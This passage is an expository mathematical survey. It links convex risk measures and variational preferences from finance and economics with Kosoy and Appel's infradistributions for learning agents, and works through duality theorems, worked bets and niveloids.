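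If the bank could buy any number of contracts, the penalty would be infinite for every q above 0.1. For any coherent measure, the penalty α(Q) is either zero or infinite. If the supervisor accepts a position with a positive expected loss under Q, every positive multiple of it is acceptable too, so α(Q) is infinite. Otherwise, α(Q) is zero. The probabilities with zero penalty form the measure's credal set.

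Other penalties may produce the same ρ, but none is smaller than α at any Q. A larger one is sometimes more convenient. For example, a bank that must satisfy several supervisors needs the largest of their capital requirements. Föllmer and Schied show that taking the smallest of the supervisors' penalties at each Q gives a penalty that represents this combined requirement. That penalty may not be convex, in which case it is not the minimal one.

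### Countably additive probabilities

With infinitely many scenarios, the separating plane may correspond to a probability that is only finitely additive. The worst-case measure ρ(X) = −inf X shows why. If the scenarios are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and X pays 1/n in scenario n, then inf X = 0 and so ρ(X) = 0. Under any countably additive Q, the expected loss is strictly negative, although it approaches zero as Q moves its weight to later scenarios. A finitely additive Q can give each single scenario probability zero and the whole set probability one. Under such a Q, the expected loss is exactly zero, so the maximum is attained.

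*Continuity from below* removes the need for probabilities that are not countably additive. It requires ρ(Xₙ) to fall to ρ(X) whenever positions Xₙ rise to X in every scenario. According to Föllmer and Weber, for bounded positions this holds exactly when α is infinite at every such probability. The supremum is then a maximum over countably additive probabilities. The worst-case measure violates the condition. If Xₙ pays 1 in the first n scenarios and 0 in the rest, the positions rise to a sure 1, whose risk is −1, but ρ(Xₙ) = 0 for every n.

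A weaker condition is enough if we don't require a single probability to attain the supremum. It uses a reference probability P only to specify which events have probability zero. Föllmer and Schied proved that ρ has a representation by countably additive probabilities that also assign those events probability zero exactly when ρ is *continuous from above*, meaning that ρ(Xₙ) rises to ρ(X) whenever Xₙ falls to X. This is equivalent to the *Fatou property*, which means that the risk of a limit of uniformly bounded positions never exceeds the lower limit of their risks. The worst-case measure satisfies this condition.

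### Two measures of the same loss

*Average Value at Risk* at level λ, also known as expected shortfall, is the average of Value at Risk over all levels from 0 to λ. For the earlier position, which loses 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise breaks even, Value at Risk is 10 at levels below 10% and 0 from there on, so its Average Value at Risk at the 20% level is 5. This is the average loss in the worst 20% of outcomes, half of which lose 10 and half of which break even.

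The dual description of Average Value at Risk gives the same capital. The measure is coherent, and its credal set consists of every Q that multiplies the probability of each event by at most 1/λ. At the 20% level this factor is 5, so the probability of the loss can rise from 0.1 to 0.5, which makes the expected loss, and therefore the capital, 5. If the position doubles, the worst Q stays the same and the capital doubles to 10.

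The *entropic risk measure* with parameter γ > 0 comes from a different acceptance rule, E_P[exp(−γX)] ≤ 1. Solving for the capital gives

ρ(X) = (1/γ) ln E_P[exp(−γX)],

which is the multiplier-preference formula with θ = 1/γ and the sign reversed, so its penalty is relative entropy divided by γ. With γ = 0.1, the position needs 10 ln(0.9 + 0.1e) ≈ 1.59. The doubled position needs 10 ln(0.9 + 0.1e²) ≈ 4.94, about three times as much.

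| Possible loss | Expected loss | Average Value at Risk, 20% | Entropic measure, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 1.59 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 4.94 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 76.98 |

The entropic measure requires less capital than the other measure for small losses and more for large ones. Its worst-case probability of a loss is about 0.23 when the possible loss is 10 and about 0.45 when it is 20. This probability approaches 1 as the possible loss grows, and the required capital approaches the loss minus about 23.

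The measures also differ in how they treat two independent copies of the position. The entropic measure is additive for independent positions, so the pair requires 3.17, compared with 4.94 for one position of twice the size. Average Value at Risk at 20% requires 10 for either. The pair loses money with probability 0.19, so all of its losses fall within the worst fifth of outcomes, and the measure is five times the expected loss, which is the same for both. Under a coherent measure, diversification never raises the capital requirement, but it does not always lower it.

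### Law invariance

Both calculations used only the probability of each loss under P. A risk measure is *law-invariant* if any two positions with the same distribution under P need the same capital, even if the losses occur in different scenarios. The limited-insurance example did not use P, and its risk measure is not law-invariant because the bank could insure against one event but not against another with the same probability.

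Most of the literature on risk measures assumes law invariance, largely for practical reasons. A bank can estimate a distribution from its past returns, or simulate one. *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026) adopts law invariance so that the risk measure can be estimated from observable data, which it calls essential in practice.

As with multiplier preferences, the other probabilities in the dual description may express caution rather than distrust of P. For a law-invariant measure, the penalty on Q depends only on how strongly Q reweights P, not on which scenarios Q makes more likely. If P gives red an even chance in both urns, bets on the two urns have the same distribution, so such a measure cannot reproduce the choices of Ellsberg's majority.

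Föllmer and Weber report a theorem of Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi that if P is *atomless*, meaning that any event of positive probability can be split into two parts of positive probability, then every law-invariant convex risk measure on bounded positions is continuous from above. Such a risk measure therefore has a representation by countably additive probabilities without a separate assumption. The fifth edition of the standard textbook, Föllmer and Schied's *Stochastic Finance*, has a new section on this subject.

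The *Kusuoka representation* expresses all of these measures in terms of Average Value at Risk. Each one is the supremum, over choices of weights, of a weighted average of Average Value at Risk at different levels minus a penalty that depends on the weights. The worst case is therefore taken over how heavily to weight the extreme tail.

Law-invariant measures still differ in how they treat a coin toss between positions. Suppose one position loses 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise gains 10. Under Average Value at Risk at 20%, it needs no capital, because losses and gains cancel in the worst fifth of outcomes. Holding nothing needs no capital either. But if a fair coin decides between the two, the chance of losing 10 falls to 0.05, the rest of the worst fifth breaks even, and the capital requirement is 2.5. Under the entropic rule, a coin toss between two acceptable positions is always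 acceptable, because the toss averages the two expected values that the rule compares with 1. Föllmer and Weber report Weber's theorem that, under mild conditions, a law-invariant measure must come from a threshold on an expected weighted loss if any such toss between two acceptable positions is acceptable and any toss between two unacceptable positions is unacceptable.

The financial crisis showed the danger of relying on P. The Turner Review, a British regulatory report of 2009, criticised excessive reliance on a single model estimated from past observations, and raised the deeper problem that some events may have no usable probabilities. In response, the international Basel rules added a "stressed" Value at Risk, which uses models drawn from periods of financial stress. General convex risk measures can go further because they need no P, but the supervisor has to decide which scenarios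 to test and how much loss to tolerate in each. Föllmer and Weber recommend combining such stress tests with whatever is known about the distribution, though in 2015 they thought the mathematics for this was still largely undeveloped.

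## Infradistributions: sets of measures with a constant attached

A bank supervisor who distrusts the reference probability P can use stress tests instead. Kosoy and Appel wanted something similar for a learning agent, because its world may contain other agents at least as complex as itself, and it cannot compute a distribution that describes such a world exactly. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls an environment *non-realizable* if the agent does not or cannot consider it possible when learning begins.

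A prior over many hypotheses does not help if each hypothesis is a single distribution, because their average is also a single distribution that the agent can compute. The agent still gives probability 1 to the false claim that the world has low computational complexity, which Kosoy called a dogmatic belief in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

### Hypotheses that guarantee a minimum

Kosoy's alternative is a hypothesis that describes only part of the world. Suppose the world is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0, while the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complex to model. The hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" is the credal set of all distributions that give this statement probability 1. The set allows every possible distribution over the odd-numbered bits, including uncomputable ones. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why a Bayesian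 could not average over the set. Kosoy answered that any average would also make definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits, and the agent has no good grounds for them.

Suppose the agent earns 1/2 for each of the next two bits it guesses correctly. If it guesses 0 for the even-numbered bit, it earns at least 1/2 whatever the other bit is. In general, if the true distribution belongs to the set, a policy's expected reward is at least its worst-case value over the set. Diffractor and Kosoy call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst case "Murphy", and note that an agent with no real opponent will do better than the guarantee.

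*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind, built for small one-step decision problems. In one test, the agent repeatedly chose between two arms of a slot machine. An unknown mechanism reset the chances of a reward before each pull, keeping them between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over these ranges, and with a prior that favours arm 1, its average reward can be as low as 0.3. But a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2, so the test only shows an advantage over badly chosen priors. The guarantee also has a drawback, since the infra-Bayesian agent would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 kept giving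 higher rewards.

An agent can also assign ordinary probabilities ζᵢ to several hypotheses with values hᵢ(f). The value of f is then Σ ζᵢ hᵢ(f), so Murphy chooses within each hypothesis but cannot choose which hypothesis is true. One critic objected that, in the worst case, anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy replied that one of the hypotheses can cap the probability of a stroke. A hypothesis under which all actions have the same value doesn't affect the agent's choice. If the agent gives 5% probability to a meteor that kills everyone whatever the agent does, it ranks its actions by their values under the hypotheses that make up the other 95%.

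### A-measures

Credal sets are enough until the agent has to update on what it observes. Kosoy explained on AXRP that applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set can lead the agent to abandon a plan it had judged best beforehand. To prevent this, the agent must also remember, for each distribution, how probable the observation was and how much expected utility came from the outcomes that the observation ruled out.

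An *a-measure* (short for affine measure) has room for both. It is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a scale factor and b ≥ 0 is a constant. Its value for a payoff function f is

λ E_μ[f] + b,

and a set H of a-measures gives f the value

h(f) = inf over (λμ, b) in H of (λ E_μ[f] + b).

This is again the lower envelope of a family of planes, where the measure m = λμ gives each plane's slopes and b gives its intercept. Unlike the measures in the economic and financial formulas, m need not have a total weight of 1.

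Many different sets H produce the same h. As with credal sets, adding limits and mixtures to H doesn't change h. Adding a raised copy of a plane doesn't change h either, because the original plane still lies below it. So whenever H contains (m, b), we can add (m, b′) for every b′ > b, which is called *upper completion*. If two sets still differ after all three additions, they give different values for some payoff.

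A *minimal point* of H is a pair (m, b) whose constant we cannot lower without leaving the set. The minimal points alone determine h, but some are redundant. In the red-and-black example with three planes, the distribution with P(red) = 3/8 and constant 5 is a minimal point, but it is halfway between two of the original planes, so it is never lower than both. Aryal and colleagues therefore store only the *extremal* minimal points, those that are not mixtures of others. Their update is linear and adds no extremal points, so the list never grows as the agent learns.

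The last requirement is normalisation, h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Since h(0) is the smallest b in the set and h(1) is the smallest λ + b, some point must have b = 0, some point must have λ + b = 1, and no point can have λ + b < 1. If a set fails this test, we can usually replace h(f) with

(h(f) − h(0)) / (h(1) − h(0)),

which ranks payoffs in the same order. For example, the single a-measure (½μ, 0.2) has h(0) = 0.2 and h(1) = 0.7, and it becomes the ordinary distribution μ. The formula breaks down when h(0) = h(1), which happens when Murphy can hold the agent to the same value whatever payoff it chooses. A Bayesian meets the same obstacle when conditioning on an event of probability zero.

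### Two versions of the duality

An *infradistribution* is a set of this kind or, equivalently, the functional h that it defines. The exact definition depends on which payoffs h has to value. In the original version, from 2020, the states form a compact metric space, such as the space of infinite bit sequences, and the payoffs are continuous functions with values between 0 and 1. The duality theorem matches each normalised set with a functional h that is monotone, concave and uniformly continuous and has h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. To recover the set from h, take all pairs (m, b) with

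b ≥ sup over f of (h(f) − m(f)),

which is the earlier intercept formula, except that m may now have negative weights.

Negative weights appear because payoffs must lie between 0 and 1. An *sa-measure* (signed affine measure) is a pair (m, b) in which b is at least as large as the total negative weight in m. Its value is never negative for these payoffs, so adding it to a point of H never produces a lower plane. Upper completion in the original version therefore adds every sa-measure to every point. For example, the plane x/4 + 3y/4 + 10 is equal to x/2 + y/2 plus the sa-measure −x/4 + y/4 + 10, so it is no longer minimal. The third plane is no longer minimal either, so on payoffs between 0 and 1 the three-plane valuation is the expectation at even odds. The theorem also requires the minimal points to be a-measures, so negative weights appear only in points that do not affect h.

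Appel later adopted a version that covers all bounded continuous payoffs, negative ones included. The states now form a *Polish space*, one that has a complete metric and a countable dense subset. The whole numbers and the real line qualify, though neither is compact. In this version, h must be monotone, concave and normalised, and must meet two further conditions:

- *Lipschitz continuity*: there is a number L such that changing a payoff by at most d in every state changes its value by at most Ld.
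- *Compact almost-support*: for every ε > 0 there is a compact set C such that, if two payoffs agree on C, their values differ by at most ε times the largest difference between the payoffs.

The matching sets contain only a-measures, upper completion only raises b, and the measures m in each set must all lie within some compact set of measures. The formulas for converting between h and H stay the same.

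A single probability on the real line has compact almost-support because, for every ε > 0, some bounded interval contains all but ε of the probability. The worst-case rule h(f) = inf f on the whole numbers lacks it, since the worst state may be arbitrarily far out. This rule represents complete ignorance about a whole number, which is therefore not an infradistribution. Complete ignorance about an infinite sequence of bits is still an infradistribution, because the space of such sequences is compact.

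Both versions allow only continuous payoffs. Appel considered allowing all bounded measurable payoffs, but the corresponding sets would then contain measures that are only finitely additive. Continuity from below removes the same complication for risk measures. Appel thought the theory could probably be extended to these payoffs if anyone needed it.

The definition changed mainly to make infradistributions easier to combine. We express "one belief or the other holds" by taking the smaller of their two values for each payoff, which corresponds to the union of their sets. We express "both hold" by taking the intersection of the sets, provided that the result is still normalised. On AXRP, Kosoy described these operations as the beginnings of a logic in which an agent could state its hypotheses. Taking intersections and measuring distances between beliefs worked poorly in the original version,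 and Appel spent a month trying to repair it before giving up. The new version also has no signed measures, and we can easily find minimal points by lowering b as far as the set allows.

One drawback is that h now contains information that an agent with utilities between 0 and 1 cannot use. For example, the measures μ and 2μ, both with b = 0, give f the value E_μ[f] when this expectation is positive and 2E_μ[f] when it is negative. Such an agent would never meet the second case, so it would behave exactly as if it believed μ. The normalisation also loses some of its motivation, because 0 and 1 are the worst and best payoffs when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, but 1 is not special among all bounded payoffs. Appel kept h(1) = 1 but allowed that there might be a better choice.

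### Classes of infradistribution

When all bounded payoffs are available, simple conditions on h correspond to simple conditions on the minimal points. In the table, a ≥ 0 and c is any constant.

| Class | Condition on h | Minimal points |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | h(af) = a h(f) | b = 0 |
| Cohomogeneous | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a h(1 + f) | λ + b = 1 |
| 1-Lipschitz | changing f by at most d in every state changes h(f) by at most d | λ ≤ 1 |
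| Constant-additive | h(f + c) = h(f) + c | λ = 1 |
| Crisp | h(af + c) = a h(f) + c | λ = 1 and b = 0 |
| Sharp | h(f) is the minimum of f over a compact set C of states | all probability distributions on C |

Homogeneity makes h linear along every ray from the constant payoff 0, and cohomogeneity does the same for rays from the constant payoff 1. In a cohomogeneous infradistribution, we can read λ as the probability that a gamble goes ahead and b as the probability that someone calls it off and pays the agent 1, though this reading doesn't work for λ above 1.

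h is constant additive if h(c) = c for every constant c. Every λ must then be 1, for the same reason that every measure in the variational formula is a probability. That argument uses constants far outside the range from 0 to 1, so h(c) = c is a much weaker condition in the original version.

Any two of homogeneity, cohomogeneity and constant additivity imply crispness, because any two of the equations b = 0, λ + b = 1 and λ = 1 imply the third. A homogeneous infradistribution that is 1-Lipschitz is also crisp. Homogeneity gives b = 0, the Lipschitz condition gives λ ≤ 1, and normalisation requires λ + b ≥ 1, so λ = 1.

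A crisp infradistribution is a credal set, and h is the worst-case expected value over that set. The unknown urn with P(red) between 0.4 and 0.6 is crisp but not sharp, because Murphy can choose the urn's composition but not the ball. The hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0 is sharp, because Murphy can choose any sequence that fits it. The three-plane valuation is constant-additive but not crisp. Lynch's *Fuzzy posets of infrabayesian distributions* (2023) uses "infradistribution" more narrowly, to mean a closed convex set of distributions, which covers only the crisp class.

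### Kosoy's bet

An exchange between Kosoy and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah shows what the other classes add. Shah had summarised the framework in the Alignment Newsletter and found worst-case reasoning an odd choice, since he saw nothing that forced it and human risk aversion seemed to him quite different from planning for the literal worst case. Kosoy replied that best-case reasoning would give the agent no guarantees. By the duality theorem, the framework also allows any concave expectation functional that meets the conditions above, which is a fairly general way to represent risk aversion.

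Shah then suggested that risk aversion and an accurate belief might lead to different bets. Suppose a fair coin produces the even-numbered bits of a sequence, and another agent, who seems to prefer 1s slightly, produces the odd-numbered bits. A risk-averse person might place a small bet that an odd-numbered bit will be 1. Someone who admits to having no reliable probability for the other agent's choices would never bet on them.

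Kosoy agreed that a crisp belief leaves no room for small bets, at least if utility is linear in money. Suppose the agent has 1/2 and can bet any part x of it, at even odds, that the outcome will be 1. Its final wealth is 1/2 + xg, where g is 1 if the agent wins and −1 if it loses. For a crisp belief,

h(1/2 + xg) = 1/2 + x h(g),

which is a straight line in x. If P(1) lies between 0.55 and 0.75, then h(g) = 0.1 and the agent should bet everything. If P(1) lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then h(g) = −0.2 and it should bet nothing. A bet on 0 has the same worst case, so it should decline that too.

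Kosoy's counterexample uses two a-measures, 3δ₀ and δ₁, where δ₀ and δ₁ are the distributions that make outcomes 0 and 1 certain. A bet of x on outcome 1 has the value

min(3(1/2 − x), 1/2 + x).

The second term is smaller for low stakes, so the value rises from 1/2 as x increases. The terms are equal at x = 1/4, where the value is 3/4. For larger x the first term is smaller, and the value falls, reaching 0 when the agent bets everything. A bet on outcome 0 only lowers the value, so the best choice is to bet 1/4 on outcome 1.

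The factor of 3 can come from updating. Suppose one distribution gave an observation three times the probability that another gave it. After the observation, the first makes outcome 0 certain and the second makes outcome 1 certain. If the agent would have received nothing had the observation not occurred, updating and then normalising gives 3δ₀ and δ₁.

This belief is homogeneous, but cohomogeneous and constant-additive beliefs can also lead to partial bets. The a-measures (δ₁, 0) and (½δ₀, ½) form a cohomogeneous belief under which the best stake on outcome 1 is 1/6, with value 2/3. Multiplier preferences are constant-additive, and with θ = 1 and a reference probability of 0.6 for outcome 1, the best stake is about 0.20.

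Appel's answer to Shah used several hypotheses instead of a single non-crisp belief. If the odd-numbered bits are partly predictable under one hypothesis and another doesn't constrain them, a good policy over many rounds is to bet occasionally and stop after repeated losses. Such a policy can start cautiously even if both hypotheses are crisp. But a mixture of crisp beliefs is also crisp, so using several hypotheses does not produce a partial stake on a single bet.

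### What fixes the constants

Kosoy's example did not settle Shah's main worry. Shah thought that some aspect of reality should determine an agent's a-measures, but in the example Kosoy seemed to have found a set that rationalised the behaviour. Economists do this deliberately when they infer a penalty from someone's choices. But an agent's designer has no choices to infer the a-measures from and has to decide which ones to use.

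Kosoy replied that even a crisp belief can be read as a guarantee. If the true distribution is in the set, expected utility is at least h(f), and if it is outside, the belief guarantees nothing. A non-crisp belief gives a guarantee that varies with the true distribution. The definition of h shows how. If (λμ, b) is in the set and λ > 0, then h(f) ≤ λE_μ[f] + b, so

E_μ[f] ≥ (h(f) − b)/λ.

A larger constant therefore weakens the guarantee for μ. When h(f) is greater than b, so does a larger scale factor.

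In Kosoy's bet, the best stake has h(f) = 3/4. The set contains each distribution with P(1) = q, scaled by 3/(1 + 2q), which gives these guarantees.

| True P(1) | Scale factor λ | Guaranteed expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 3 | 1/4 |

Kosoy concluded that a non-crisp infradistribution is a *fuzzy* property of the true distribution, which is where the word "crisp" comes from. Distributions can belong to a fuzzy set to different degrees, which a credal set doesn't allow. Kosoy noted that this reading is exact for homogeneous, cohomogeneous and constant-additive infradistributions. In the homogeneous case, we can take 1/λ as the degree of membership, which gives 1, 2/3 and 1/3 for the three rows of the table. In the constant-additive case, the degree depends only on b. Outside these classes, the same distribution can appear with several combinations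 of λ and b. The combination that gives the strongest guarantee may depend on the payoff, so no single number can serve as the distribution's degree of membership.

The fuzzy reading gives a set of a-measures a meaning, but it only partly explains where the numbers come from. When the agent reaches a belief by updating a credal set, the earlier probabilities and the payoffs in the excluded outcomes determine every λ and b, but nothing comparable determines them for an initial belief. Kosoy's reply treats those numbers as part of a specification, in which the designer decides how much the agent should be sure of achieving under each possible truth. Kosoy also reported a theorem, unpublished at the time, that an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can express virtually any such requirement. Under the theorem's mild assumptions, any series of increasingly strict demands on a policy has a corresponding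 hypothesis whose optimal policies are exactly those that meet the strictest demand any policy can meet.

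## Where the three representations are the same theorem

A constant-additive infradistribution attaches one constant to each probability distribution, much as a variational preference or a convex risk measure attaches a penalty. With finitely many states and payoffs of any size, the three dual descriptions use exactly the same numbers for these constants and penalties. Herzberg (2010), in *Social choice of convex risk measures through Arrovian aggregation of variational preferences*, calls variational preferences "the ordinal equivalents of convex risk measures". A short proof extends the equivalence to these infradistributions.

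### One penalty under three names

Let H be an infradistribution on finitely many states, and suppose that h(k) = k for every constant k, positive or negative. If (λμ, b) belongs to H, where μ is a probability distribution, then k ≤ λk + b for every k, which is possible only if λ = 1. So the measure in every pair in H is a probability distribution, as in the variational formula.

For each μ, let β(μ) be the lowest b for which (μ, b) is in H, or ∞ if there is none. A lowest b exists because H is closed and has no negative constants. Upper completion puts every higher b into H as well, so H consists of exactly the points on or above the graph of β, and

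h(f) = min over μ of (E_μ[f] + β(μ)).

A function is convex exactly when the region above its graph is convex, and lower semicontinuous exactly when that region is closed, so β has both properties. Setting f = 0 shows that h(0) is the smallest value of β. The normalisation h(0) = 0 therefore means the smallest penalty is zero, and h(1) = 1 follows.

These are the three conditions on the economists' ambiguity index. If payoffs are utilities, V(f) = h(u(f)) is a variational functional with c = β. Conversely, the points on or above the graph of any ambiguity index form a constant-additive infradistribution.

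The functional ρ = −h is nonincreasing, convex and cash-additive, as a convex risk measure must be. Föllmer and Schied (2008), in *Convex and coherent risk measures*, call h a *concave monetary utility functional*. Their penalty α(μ) is the largest expected loss under μ among acceptable positions, meaning those with h(X) ≥ 0. We need to check that it equals β(μ). For any payoff f, the position f − h(f) has value zero, so it is acceptable, and its expected loss is h(f) − E_μ[f]. Conversely, an acceptable X has an expected loss of at most h(X) − E_μ[X]. So α(μ) is the supremum of h(f) − E_μ[f] over all payoffs, which is the intercept formula for β(μ) and also the formula that recovers c* from a person's certainty equivalents.

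The three theorems can look different because their conventions differ. Föllmer and Schied only require ρ(0) to be finite, so the smallest penalty may not be zero. Replacing ρ(X) with ρ(X) − ρ(0) makes it zero by adding ρ(0) to every penalty. Normalising an infradistribution has the same effect here, because it divides by h(1) − h(0), which is 1. Economists can skip this step because adding a constant to every penalty leaves the ranking of acts unchanged, and Herzberg requires only that the penalty be bounded below.

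Units matter more, because a bank measures capital in a currency, but a ranking of acts does not fix the unit of utility. A preference therefore determines h only up to a change of scale, which replaces h(f) with a·h(f/a) for some a > 0. Herzberg's identification also assumes that outcomes are amounts of money and that utility is linear in money. If utility is curved, h is still constant-additive in utility, but adding a sure euro to an act need not raise its value by a euro.

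Herzberg used the link to extend Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to risk measures. Suppose a finite group wants a rule that merges its members' variational preferences into one ranking. The rule must work for a rich enough range of preferences, respect unanimous rankings, and rank any two acts using only how each member ranks those two. Herzberg proved that such a rule always copies the ranking of one fixed member. Yet a bank with two supervisors can hold the larger of the two capital requirements, which is also a convex risk measure and makes neither supervisor a dictator. This is possible because the bank compares amounts of money, which rankings alone do not provide.

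### A bet with a quadratic penalty

Take two states, 0 and 1, and a bet that pays 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. Let q be the probability of state 1, with penalty 2(q − 1/2)². This is the Gini index for a fair coin, so the example is the mean-variance preference from before. The value of the bet is the minimum of

q + 2(q − 1/2)².

The derivative, 1 + 4(q − 1/2), is zero at q = 1/4, where the total is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The table compares this bet with the same bet plus a sure 1, and with a bet at double the stake.

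| Payoff in states 0 and 1 | Minimising q | Expected payoff | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/4 | 5/4 | 1/8 | 11/8 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Adding 1 to the payoff in both states raises the value by 1 and does not change the minimising q. Doubling the stake lowers the minimising q despite the larger penalty, so the value rises only to 1/2 rather than doubling to 3/4.

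For an economist, the first row describes someone indifferent between the bet and a sure utility of 3/8. This person prefers the bet to a sure 0.35 but prefers a sure 0.7 to the doubled bet, a reversal that only the weak form of certainty independence allows.

For a supervisor, the capital requirement is −3/8, so the bank may take out 3/8 in cash and still hold an acceptable position. It would then lose 3/8 in state 0 and gain 5/8 in state 1. Under q = 1/4 its expected loss is (3/4)(3/8) − (1/4)(5/8) = 1/8, which is the most the supervisor tolerates in that stress test. In every other test, the expected loss is below the tolerated limit. If the bank doubles its original position, it may take out only 1/2.

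Föllmer and Schied also give a formula for such values that uses only the reference probability. For a penalty of this kind,

h(X) = sup over z of (E[v(X − z)] + z),

where the expectation treats the coin as fair and, in this example, v(x) = x − x²/2 up to x = 1 and 1/2 beyond it. One can think of taking z for certain and judging the remainder by v. The best split of the bet is z = 1/2, which leaves a gain or loss of 1/2. The expected value of v is then −1/8, and the total is again 3/8.

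As an infradistribution, the example is the set of pairs (μ, b) on or above a parabola. The a-measure with q = 1/4 and b = 1/8 determines the bet's value. Every point on the parabola is extremal, because none is a mixture of other points in the set, so an agent that stores a finite list of a-measures can only approximate this belief. The belief guarantees an expected payoff of at least 3/8 − 2(q − 1/2)² if the true probability is q. The guarantee is 3/8 for a fair coin and 1/4 for q = 1/4. At q = 0 it is −1/8, which is uninformative because the bet never pays less than 0.

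### Niveloids

All three frameworks rely heavily on constant additivity and monotonicity, even before concavity is assumed. *Niveloids* (Dolecki and Greco, 1995) studies functionals with these two properties. A *niveloid* is an isotone (monotone) functional that commutes with the addition of finite constants. This definition is the title of an earlier French note by Dolecki and Greco, cited in *Flexible niveloids* (Dolecki, 1999). Value at Risk with its sign reversed is a niveloid, although it is not concave. The object common to the three frameworks is a concave niveloid with h(0) = 0.

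*Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) defines niveloids by a single inequality,

h(f) − h(g) ≤ sup (f − g),

where the supremum is over states. To derive it from the two properties, let s be this supremum. Then f ≤ g + s in every state, so h(f) ≤ h(g + s) = h(g) + s. In the other direction, if f ≤ g, the supremum is at most zero and h(f) ≤ h(g). If f = g + k, the inequality gives h(f) − h(g) ≤ k, and exchanging f and g gives h(f) − h(g) ≥ k. The inequality also shows that changing a payoff by at most d in every state changes its value by at most d, so a constant-additive functional always meets Appel's Lipschitz condition.

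The first half of this argument assumes that h is defined at g + s. This always holds on a *tube*, a set of payoffs that contains g + s for every member g and every constant s. On a small set of payoffs, h can have both properties and still violate the inequality. Suppose a supervisor has ruled on only two positions, requiring nothing for an empty portfolio and 5 for a risky position that can never lose more than 2. The rulings satisfy monotonicity, and cash additivity holds trivially because the positions do not differ by a constant. The inequality fails because the requirements differ by 5, while the risky position pays at most 2 less than the empty one. No monetary risk measure fits both rulings, since adding 2 in cash makes the risky position at least as good as the empty one.

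Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2014), in *Niveloids and their extensions*, worked out when a functional on a small domain extends to a niveloid on the whole space. They describe this as checking whether a regulator's policy is consistent with monetary risk measurement when only part of the policy is known. If the inequality holds throughout the small domain, one extension gives each new payoff f the value

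sup over known g of (h(g) + inf (f − g)).

Each term is a lower bound, because f is at least g plus the constant inf (f − g). The inequality ensures that none of these bounds exceeds a value the supervisor has already set.

A concave extension requires a stronger condition than the inequality. Suppose a supervisor requires capital of 1 for a position that loses 4 in state 0 only, 1 for a position that loses 4 in state 1 only, and 2 for a sure loss of 2. These three requirements satisfy the inequality, so some monetary risk measure fits them. No convex risk measure does, because the sure loss is an equal mixture of the other two positions, and convexity would then limit its requirement to at most 1.

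### Payoffs between 0 and 1

The proof that λ = 1 used constants of unlimited size. If payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, as in the original version of infradistributions, h(k) = k applies only to constants in that range. For these constants, every plane with b ≥ 0 and λ + b ≥ 1 satisfies k ≤ λk + b, and normalisation already requires those two inequalities. The condition h(k) = k adds only that at least one plane is an ordinary expectation, with λ = 1 and b = 0. The other planes can have any λ that normalisation allows.

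For example, let a payoff be x in state 0 and y in state 1, with value

h(x, y) = min((x + y)/2, 2x).

Every constant k from 0 to 1 has value min(k, 2k) = k. But the payoff (0, 1/2) has value 0, and adding 1/2 in both states gives (1/2, 1), which has value 3/4, so the value rises by more than the constant added. Checking a negative constant would have revealed the problem immediately, since h(−1, −1) = −2 instead of −1.

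Full constant additivity excludes this example even if we apply it only when the new payoff lies between 0 and 1. This limited form is also enough to represent a concave functional by probabilities with penalties. Ball's proof covers people with bounded utilities, and weak certainty independence only adds constants that keep utility in range.

The penalties remain partly undetermined, as they do for a person with bounded utility. In the quadratic example, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the minimising probabilities lie between 1/4 and 3/4. The bet is worth 3/8, but the doubled bet, whose payoffs go outside that range, could be worth anything from 3/8 to 5/8. The smallest penalty consistent with the known values, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call c*, gives 3/8, and the largest, d*, gives 5/8. The quadratic formula gives 1/2. Appel converts an infradistribution on [0, 1] into one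 for all bounded payoffs by taking the largest extension, which would value the doubled bet at 5/8.

### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, the frameworks start from different payoffs. Economists usually begin with acts that have finitely many outcomes, financial mathematicians often with all bounded measurable positions, and Appel with bounded continuous payoffs. On the real line, a continuous function with finitely many values must be constant, so the economists' class and Appel's share only the constants. The niveloid inequality partly connects the classes, because every bounded measurable function is a uniform limit of functions with finitely many values. A functional's values on those functions therefore determine its values on all bounded measurable functions, including the continuous ones.

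Restricting h to continuous payoffs can lose information. Let the state be a number between 0 and 1. One cautious rule values a payoff at its lowest level anywhere, and another does the same but ignores any set of states with total length zero. The rules agree on every continuous payoff, so they define the same infradistribution. They are different risk measures, because if a payoff is 0 at the single point 1/2 and 1 everywhere else, the first rule values it at 0 and the second at 1.

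The choice of payoffs also affects how easily we can avoid probabilities that are only finitely additive. With a reference probability, continuity from above is enough for a representation by countably additive probabilities. *Lower semicontinuity of monotone functionals in the mixed topology on C_b* (2022) notes that it is not enough for all bounded measurable payoffs without a reference probability. For bounded continuous payoffs on a Polish space it is enough again, as *Convex Increasing Functionals on C_b(X) Spaces* (2022) proves. (Both papers study the increasing convex functional −h(−f), which exchanges "above" and "below".)

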